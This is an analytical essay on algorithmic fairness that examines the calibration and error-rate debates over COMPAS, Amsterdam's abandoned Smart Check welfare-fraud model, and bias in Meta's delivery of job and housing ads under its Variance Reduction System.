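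Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of their group. It leaves open whether a court uses fair predictions unfairly. He accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence that something is wrong. He also doubts that calibration is enough for fairness. On the Broward figures, scoring every Black defendant 0.514 and every white defendant 0.394 would be calibrated for both groups, even though it judged everyone by race alone. Hedden suggests that fairness may also require ignoring group membership, but he would be inclined to keep calibration if the two ever conflicted.

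Several replies question whether the rooms resemble real groups. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises one reply, which argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Defendants have no labels giving their true chances of reoffending. A score like COMPAS has to estimate a person's risk from what happened to other people, so someone has to choose which facts make two people similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument from David Grant. People from disadvantaged groups often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who are unlikely to reoffend find it harder to show it. This problem doesn't arise in the rooms, because the labels are equally informative about everyone.

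In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes the idea that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them will not be calibrated for others. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group made up of just the people it got wrong. The problem also arises with less artificial groups. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but in ProPublica's analysis 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. A judge who knows only that the score is calibrated for Black and white defendants therefore does not know what it means for a Black woman.

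Defenders can answer that calibration matters only for groups such as races and sexes. That seems sensible, but these groups matter because of their history and how society treats them, and the coin example is designed to exclude both. Hedden's argument shows that unequal error rates are not necessarily unfair, but it gives much less reason to ignore them in Broward County.

Some philosophers have proposed alternatives to calibration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Benjamin Eva wants differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates, because it seems unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The encyclopedia's objection is that fairness sometimes means ignoring such differences, as when an airport screens every passenger's bag. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, replace calibration with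 a weaker condition called Spanning, which only requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. A tool can meet this condition and also have equal error rates. But scores running from 0.1 to 0.9 would meet it for almost any group, however badly they matched individual risks, so a judge would learn little from knowing that a tool had met it.

### Rearrest as a flawed label

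ProPublica and Northpointe both counted a new arrest as a new crime. Anyone who doubts that arrests reliably indicate crime can refuse to choose between their fairness measures, because both depend on the same arrest records.

According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended. The missing offences distort comparisons between groups less if the police miss the same share in each group than if they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

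Two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom commit another crime. The police catch 300 offenders in the group they watch closely and 200 in the other. The recorded base rates are therefore 30% and 20%, and a score calibrated to the records will rate the first group as riskier, although both reoffended at the same rate. Equalising error rates would not correct this, because the records count 200 undetected offenders in the first group and 300 in the second as innocent. In effect, the tool would have to be equally lenient towards the uncaught people in both groups, including these offenders.

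We don't know how much of the difference between 51% and 39% in Broward this explains, because the county's records contain only the crimes the authorities learned about. The objection holds only if policing distorts the comparison enough to matter, which is plausible but needs evidence from outside the records. Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar, and others have proposed relying on arrests for violent crime, which they think depend less on where the police patrol. But violent reoffending is rarer, and ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged for it were later arrested for a violent crime. A court that switched to predicting these arrests would have to accept many more false alarms for each correct warning.

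Abandoning the score would not remove the problem either, because a judge who decides bail without software still sees the defendant's arrest record and may give it more weight than a formula would.

### What courts do with the scores

Broward County mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica reported that courts elsewhere used risk scores at every stage, from setting bonds onwards, and laws in Pennsylvania and Virginia allow them in sentencing. By contrast, the federal courts built their own tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to help probation officers decide how much supervision a released person needs and to reduce the risk of another offence. Equal false positive rates matter more in pretrial and sentencing decisions, where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom.

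Courts adopted such tools on little evidence. A 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh covered 19 risk-assessment tools used in the United States and found that, for most of them, only one or two American studies had checked whether the predictions were valid. The tools' developers had often carried out those studies themselves. Chouldechova nevertheless warns against giving up on statistical tools, because a large literature finds that they tend to predict more accurately than professionals do.

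A score affects a defendant only through what a judge does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2019 study by Albright of judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores but could override them. The judges more often demanded cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was Black. Even a score that satisfied ProPublica's measure could therefore lead to unequal treatment, and an audit of the software alone would not reveal this. To detect it, a county would need to compare the final decisions for defendants with the same score.

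Police in Britain altered the Harm Assessment Risk Tool because of concern that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) counts this among a few cases in which treating the problem as a discriminatory algorithm led to a remedy. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the standard textbooks on algorithmic fairness, now thinks that fairness measures are at best warning signs about the whole system of decisions, and that nobody should treat them as conditions to satisfy.

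On this view, the argument over COMPAS should have started with whether courts may detain people for predicted crimes at all. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, using a formula that defendants could not inspect. Narayanan does not claim to settle whether that is ever justified, but points out that equal error rates and calibration have no bearing on it. Some scholars fear that improving the scores will delay deeper reform, and Narayanan considers this hard to test. A court that continues to detain people because of predicted risk must still decide which errors to equalise. It can also give each defendant the score, the facts behind it and a chance to dispute them before the judge rules.

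## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: fairness guidance followed in full

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a self-learning model to pick out risky applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, when the model selected parents, officials suspended their benefits and investigated them. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

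Amsterdam had this history in mind when, in 2019, it began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and later gave several versions of it to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the journalists' methods, and their article *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), available from the Pulitzer Center, describes the project's history.

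### The purpose and the data

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. By the city's figures, investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

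According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim of the model was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label, "investigation-worthy", covered honest errors as well as fraud, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently. Sennay Ghebreab, whose laboratory at the University of Amsterdam advised the city, points out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that this group commits more fraud. The training cases were also unrepresentative, since more than half had the label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people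 on welfare.

The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about an applicant, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 facts, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. This fitted the City of Amsterdam's own guidance, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which attributes many biases to models that base decisions on sensitive information such as age or gender. The first version of Smart Check was still biased, although it used none of these facts directly.

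### The choice of fairness measure

The city chose to equalise the "false positive share", the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The false positive rate is instead the share wrongly flagged among only those applicants in the group who did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports calculated both for the first model, along with two other measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
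|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city rejected the last measure because it thought the measure captured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

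However, the city's measure also depends on how many people in each group need investigating. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed it. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. Those non-Dutch applicants could reasonably have preferred equal false positive rates. As with COMPAS, different base rates meant the city could not satisfy every measure.

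### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the team ran the first model on the previous year's applications. Staff then checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

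The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. They showed the opposite bias, more often wrongly investigating women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 have the label "investigation-worthy", and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 have it. A standard form of reweighting counts each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, and swaps these weights for people without the label. Half of each group then has the label in the reweighted data. Nationality is not an input to the model, but reweighting makes facts that mainly distinguish one group from the other less useful for predicting the label.

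Reweighting involves a value judgement. It corrects an error if the difference between the groups came from caseworkers' prejudice, but if the difference was real, the city gives up some accuracy so that people don't bear the consequences of what others in their group have done. No one can tell from the labels alone which is true.

The correction worked on past data, where the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the team had corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained. The groups also now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

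Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs between groups as unavoidable, which seems too strong. Helping one group doesn't have to harm another, and the city could have included parents in its tests and its weights. But each added characteristic leaves fewer cases in each group. Dividing 3,400 cases by sex, Western or non-Western nationality, parenthood and three age bands would create 24 groups averaging about 140 cases, and some would have far fewer.

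Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a similar objection in a letter to officials. He warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The reviewers and the Participation Council

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its risks to privacy and human rights and described it in the public Algorithm Register, much as the EU's AI Act provides for high-risk systems. In the register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025. It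 now marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes this claim.

Amsterdam also gave its staff a checklist of six questions for each flagged application, to prevent a problem seen in the childcare scandal. There, officials knew that an application had a high risk score but not why, and some told investigators that they may have looked harder for evidence to confirm it. Çapkurt (2025), a legal scholar and vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, describes both the problem and the checklist in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, an article on legal protection against risk profiling. Applicants could refuse to let the model process their data, but nobody did, perhaps because they trusted the city or worried that refusing would look suspicious.

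The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients and their representatives, opposed the project. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data was disproportionate. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control.

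In response, the team removed age and reduced the number of facts the model used, but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for welfare recipients for decades, said they had distrusted the plan from the start.

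In *Slimme Check*, an account on the city's research site Openresearch.amsterdam, Goelzer (2024) concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role". It did change the model, but the participation council had asked the city to stop, and the city treated its answer mainly as advice on which facts to use. Bachmann and colleagues, by contrast, want the people affected to help decide whether to build a system at all. The elected city council also had little say, because it learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

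In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024), it did so because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The city said it would prepare a new arrangement and consult organisations representing recipients in the meantime. The decision does not connect the abolition with Smart Check.

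### The live pilot

Between April and August 2023, the model scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. It was supposed to reduce investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased them and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking applications that needed investigating. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

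| Who did the screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past data | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt also cites a letter in which the alderman for social affairs told the city council that the model selected cases more effectively than staff had.

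It isn't clear who is right about effectiveness. In the fairest test, caseworkers would have screened the same applications without seeing the model's results. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application at the same time, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. The journalists also had to rely on totals the city calculated, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

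The city had better grounds for calling the bias analysis inconclusive. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. With numbers this small, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five, even if the model treated both sexes alike. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the city would have needed about 5,500 applications, more than three times as many as it had.

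De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. At the pilot's pace, that might have provided enough applications, but only if they had left the model unchanged. The extension would also have meant investigating more people because of a model the team suspected of discriminating.

In November 2023 the alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

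The official reason was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody ever can, and that what matters is how much bias is acceptable. Before a pilot begins, a city can make this value judgement by setting the largest gap it will accept, then work out how many applications it needs to detect a gap of that size.

### Why the correction failed on new applicants

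The excess of flags is easier to explain than the bias. The model was trained on cases where more than half needed investigating, but it then scored ordinary applicants, few of whom needed it. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for the pilot and that raising it would easily have solved this problem. Raising the threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias, however.

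A model can make equal errors about two groups in one population and unequal errors in another. In the earlier example, the city equalised the false positive share at 13.7%, with false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. Suppose the model then scores new applicants, and only 5% of each group need investigating. If its false positive rates stay the same, it will wrongly flag 25% of all Dutch applicants and 32% of all non-Dutch ones. The shares were equal in the past data only because a higher proportion of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating.

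This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the pilot Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often. The way caseworkers had chosen the past cases may explain the reversal. They had wrongly investigated Dutch nationals more often, so a larger share of the Dutch people in the training data would have done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch people would then have looked riskier than they were, and the first model would have learned to flag them more. Reweighting removed this difference among people whom caseworkers had already suspected. If the difference was smaller among applicants in general, reweighting would have overcorrected and moved the errors onto Dutch applicants.

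The published figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The explanation also doesn't account for the reversal of the bias between men and women, since the team had not tried to correct that bias. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, and some of the change may have been chance.

A developer can look for such a reversal by running the corrected model on new applications before anyone acts on its scores. But checking only the flagged applications doesn't reveal whom the model missed. A more reliable test of fairness would require staff to also investigate a random sample of unflagged applicants, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

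### Whether the process worked

One view is that the process succeeded because the city decided to stop. De Koning had valued the city's willingness to see whether the model would work instead of insisting that it must. The city looked for bias, believed it had found some and ended the project after one pilot. In the childcare scandal, by contrast, false accusations continued for six years.

But it took the city 20 months to reach the outcome that the Participation Council had asked for, and by then real applicants had been through the pilot. The decision also depended on an alderman who was willing to abandon several years of work even though his own staff wanted to continue. The recent scandal probably made that easier, and a city without one might have given the team its extra year.

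De Zwart, by contrast, told the journalists that the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government should be allowed to use data about past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do. Amnesty International and some welfare recipients think that public bodies should not use AI for such decisions at all. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow it under strict conditions, including that the model not use protected characteristics such as gender.

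The pilot doesn't show that de Zwart is right about the purpose. One model failed, but a larger dataset or a better threshold might have produced one that passed. His objection would apply to that model too, because it concerns what the government may do to people, not how evenly the government does it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, similarly argued that the city's many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, that "you cannot put into a checkbox".

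Anyone who rejects the model still has to say how the city should choose whom to investigate. Until 2007, the city visited every applicant at home. Choosing people at random would treat all groups alike, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 people investigated would not have committed fraud. The city could also investigate far fewer people and accept more overpayments, though some recipients would then have to repay money they had already spent.

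The city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The model had wrongly flagged the same groups more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, calls the city's choice "a bit like no decision", because de Zwart's concerns about complex, overlapping biases apply to people too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias it made no systematic attempt to correct. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so.

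Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the model did not make the screening fair. But the pilot gave no clear evidence that the model was fairer than the caseworkers or better at the job, so it doesn't follow that the city should have kept it. The stronger conclusion is that the city should have treated what it learned about its caseworkers as a problem to solve. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In a letter answering a motion about staff bias, the City of Amsterdam wrote that it would distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and unintentional mistakes. That could make a wrong investigation less harmful, but it wouldn't change whom caseworkers choose to investigate.

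Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling in the Netherlands threatens the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial, and that widespread secrecy leaves people powerless to challenge the profiling. The complaint about secrecy applies less to Smart Check, since Amsterdam told applicants about the model and opened it to journalists. But Çapkurt finds it unclear whether the people the model flagged ever learned why.

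De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also need personal data and could overlook some groups. But a false positive might result only in an unnecessary letter, while in Smart Check it could lead to a home visit from an investigator.

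## Facebook's job and housing advertisements: who sees them

Facebook's parent company, Meta, lets advertisers choose an audience, and its software then selects who in that audience sees each advertisement. Researchers have found that the software can divide an audience sharply by sex or race even when the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. Someone who is never shown a job advertisement doesn't know they missed it, whereas people flagged by Smart Check could at least expect to hear from an investigator.

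### Targeting and delivery

Advertisers choose the audience for an ad, which is called targeting, and the platform chooses who in that audience sees it, which is called delivery. Early criticism was mostly about targeting. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. In 2019, to settle lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. Facebook still used its own software to select who in the targeted audience saw each ad.

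Whenever Facebook has space for an ad on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

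Suppose a garage bids $2 a click to advertise a mechanic's job. Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click, and the quality score adds $0.01. The ad is then worth $0.05 in an auction to reach a man and $0.04 in one to reach a woman. If the best rival ad is worth $0.045 in both, only men see the garage's ad. Real rivals vary from person to person, so real results are less extreme, but an auction can still turn a small difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who hears about a job. The garage could reach the women too by bidding more than $2.33. However, Facebook usually bids on the advertiser's behalf and does not reveal what each user cost, so the garage may never learn that it needed to bid more.

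Prices can also skew who sees an ad. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, an employer with a small budget will lose more of the auctions to show women its ad, whatever the ad looks like.

### The experiments

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested both effects by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of their own ads, which people saw millions of times. In each experiment they targeted the same audience and changed one thing, such as the picture or the budget.

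To build audiences without selecting for sex or interests, the researchers generated lists of a million random phone numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each. Viewers' race was harder to measure, because Facebook reports where an ad's viewers live but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build an audience with white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so that they could infer viewers' race from their region. They also built an audience with the regions swapped, to check that differences between the regions did not explain the results. About a tenth of the views came from outside the chosen regions, so the method could not classify them.

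Budget alone changed the audience for the same ad, from more than 55% men on the lowest budgets to less than 45% men on the highest. Content had a much larger effect. Ads about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% men, and ads about cosmetics one that was over 90% women.

Facebook's software probably classified the pictures in ads and predicted who would like them. To test whether people's clicks could explain the difference in delivery, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently, and viewers could not have caused this because the ads looked the same to them.

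The researchers then ran ads for real kinds of jobs, all aimed at the same people and set to attract as many clicks as possible. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

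These figures cover only the researchers' own ads, so they do not show how skewed job ads are on average. Advertisers also choose whether Facebook maximizes views or clicks, and choosing views might produce a different audience. But an employer who wants applicants has an obvious reason to ask for clicks, and that request does not mention sex or race.

The campaign group Global Witness later found similar patterns in Europe. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's interview with a lawyer involved in the Dutch case. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that in France, women made up 93% of those who saw an ad for a preschool teacher and 6% of those who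 saw one for a mechanic. Neutral pictures did not prevent the skew, so an employer can't rely on careful ad design to avoid it.

### The American settlement

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. The case moved to a federal court, where the Justice Department sued in June 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists three practices the government challenged: letting advertisers select people by protected characteristics, offering a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and using protected characteristics to decide who would see an ad.

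The two sides settled immediately, and the court approved the agreement on 27 June 2022. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but trivial for a company of its size. It denied wrongdoing, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) states that it is not a finding of liability. Meta also had to change its software, which mattered much more than the penalty.

One was to stop using Special Ad Audiences, the tool for finding similar people, for housing ads. Facebook had introduced it after the 2019 settlement to replace an older tool, Lookalike Audiences, and had said the new version would not consider sex or race. Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that found demographic bias in both. As with Amsterdam's first model, leaving sensitive facts out of the inputs had not prevented bias.

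The settlement also required Meta to change how it delivers housing ads by building the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which measures who is seeing an ad and corrects imbalances while the ad is running. Meta chose to apply the system to job and credit ads as well, though the settlement did not require it.

### How the correction works

The VRS compares an ad's *eligible audience* with its *actual audience*. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who has seen the ad. The system uses the sex users put in their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes.

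The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the audience that saw the ad. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 90% of an ad's views go to men, as with the lumber ads. The variance is ½ × (|50 − 90| + |50 − 10|) = 40%, which means that 40% of the views would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience. To reduce the variance to 10%, the share of men would have to fall to 60%.

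When an ad is reaching too many men, the system lowers its bids for some people or raises them for others. The part that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad, but not that person's sex or race. It has learned from past ads which adjustment will probably reduce the imbalance. But as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out, if the system works, the effect is the same as if it had used sex and race directly.

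This is a form of demographic parity, and the result depends on the choice of baseline. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly white town, the eligible audience is mostly white, and the VRS will aim to show the ad to a mostly white audience. The settlement also weights each eligible person by how many ads they have recently seen. If women are half of an audience but see 60% of all the ads shown to it, the system aims for 60% women.

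The Justice Department and Meta also had to decide how much imbalance to tolerate. They agreed that a set share of housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10%, and a smaller share within 5%. The table gives these targets for ads with more than 1,000 views. It also gives the results for May to August 2024, taken from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed the system.

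| Variance | Share of ads required | Share of ads achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 views. Guidehouse found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, and that the calculation omitted some views because Meta lacked the information to classify the viewer. It judged that neither problem affected its conclusion.

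Meta proposed Guidehouse for the job and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data and recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It could therefore catch errors in Meta's arithmetic, but would have had much more trouble noticing errors in the totals.

### What independent tests found

Imana and colleagues ran their own test, using only what any advertiser can see. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switches on the VRS. None of the ads was for housing, because Facebook can reject housing ads that lack the label. The subjects included a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

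The VRS worked well for race, reducing the variance from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for sex, since 15 of the 18 ads were already within 5%. The researchers could not see the true eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average results of the ads that used the VRS, which probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. Even so, a golf ad and an ad for a hair product aimed at Black women are unlikely to have reached such similar audiences by chance.

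Ads with the VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it makes groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Each ad had a budget of only $20 and ran for a day, so the losses could be different for a large advertiser. But the researchers also tried splitting the budget, which reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost. Some of the loss therefore came from Meta's design, and fairness did not require it.

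The settlement's terms also have gaps. They count views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero. They also give small and large ads equal weight, and for race they let 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. Using the spending on 32,867 political ads, Imana and colleagues estimated that if the exempt ads were the largest ones, they would account for 79% of all views. The targets would have allowed Meta to exempt the largest ads, but the estimate doesn't show that it did.

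Job ads may have benefited much less than housing ads. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its views went to Black users, compared with 60–65% with no label and 55–60% with a job or credit label. They tested only one ad this way, three times for each label. But Meta had the same technology available for all three labels, and it worked properly only for housing, which had legally binding targets. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil-rights lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica in 2022 that removing algorithmic bias had never been a matter of feasibility: "It's a question of will." The job-ad results fit that view better than the housing results do.

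### After June 2026

The agreement was to last four years. When the two sides settled on the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gave 27 June 2026 as the end date for court oversight. The court record showed no early termination or extension as of November 2025, and neither side appears to have announced an extension since. The oversight, binding targets and outside reviews have therefore almost certainly ended.

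It is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS. Meta still limits targeting, according to *Special Ad Categories*, its guide for advertisers, updated in May 2026. People advertising housing, jobs or financial products in the United States, Canada or Europe can't select one sex, and generally can't narrow the age range. In the United States and Canada, they must cover at least a 15-mile radius around any place they choose. These rules don't stop Facebook's software from choosing who within the audience sees an ad, and the broader the audience an employer has to accept, the more people the software has to choose from.

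### The European rulings

The American settlement did not apply to Europe. After Global Witness's tests, complaints went to equality bodies in the Netherlands and France. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex, and that Meta's Irish subsidiary had failed in its duty of care towards Dutch users. It did not find discrimination by age, although some age groups had seen more of the ads than others in the tests. France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, ruled against Meta in October 2025 and gave the company three months to fix the problem.

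Meta had argued in the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In France it defended the system itself, saying its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an ad. It compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

The comparison has some force. Few people would think a maker of football boots wrongs gardeners by not advertising in the gardening magazine, even if more women than men read it. An employer with little money wants applicants, and users would rather not see ads that don't interest them. To see what Meta's approach can gain, suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women use Facebook in a town, and 300 of the men and 100 of the women would want a mechanic's job. A garage can afford to show its ad to 4,000 people, and Facebook can't tell which individuals of either sex are interested.

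| | Split by predicted interest (6% women) | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Men who see the ad | 3,760 | 2,000 |
| Women who see the ad | 240 | 2,000 |
| Interested men who see it | about 113 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Interested women who see it | about 2 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Interested people who see it | about 115 | 80 |

The skewed delivery reaches 44% more potential applicants, so Meta's claim to serve the employer is true here. But an interested man has a 38% chance of seeing the ad, compared with 2.4% for an equally interested woman. Men in this town are three times as likely as women to be interested in the job, but interested men are about 16 times as likely as interested women to see the ad. The equal split gives interested people of both sexes the same 20% chance, so it satisfies equal opportunity as well as demographic parity.

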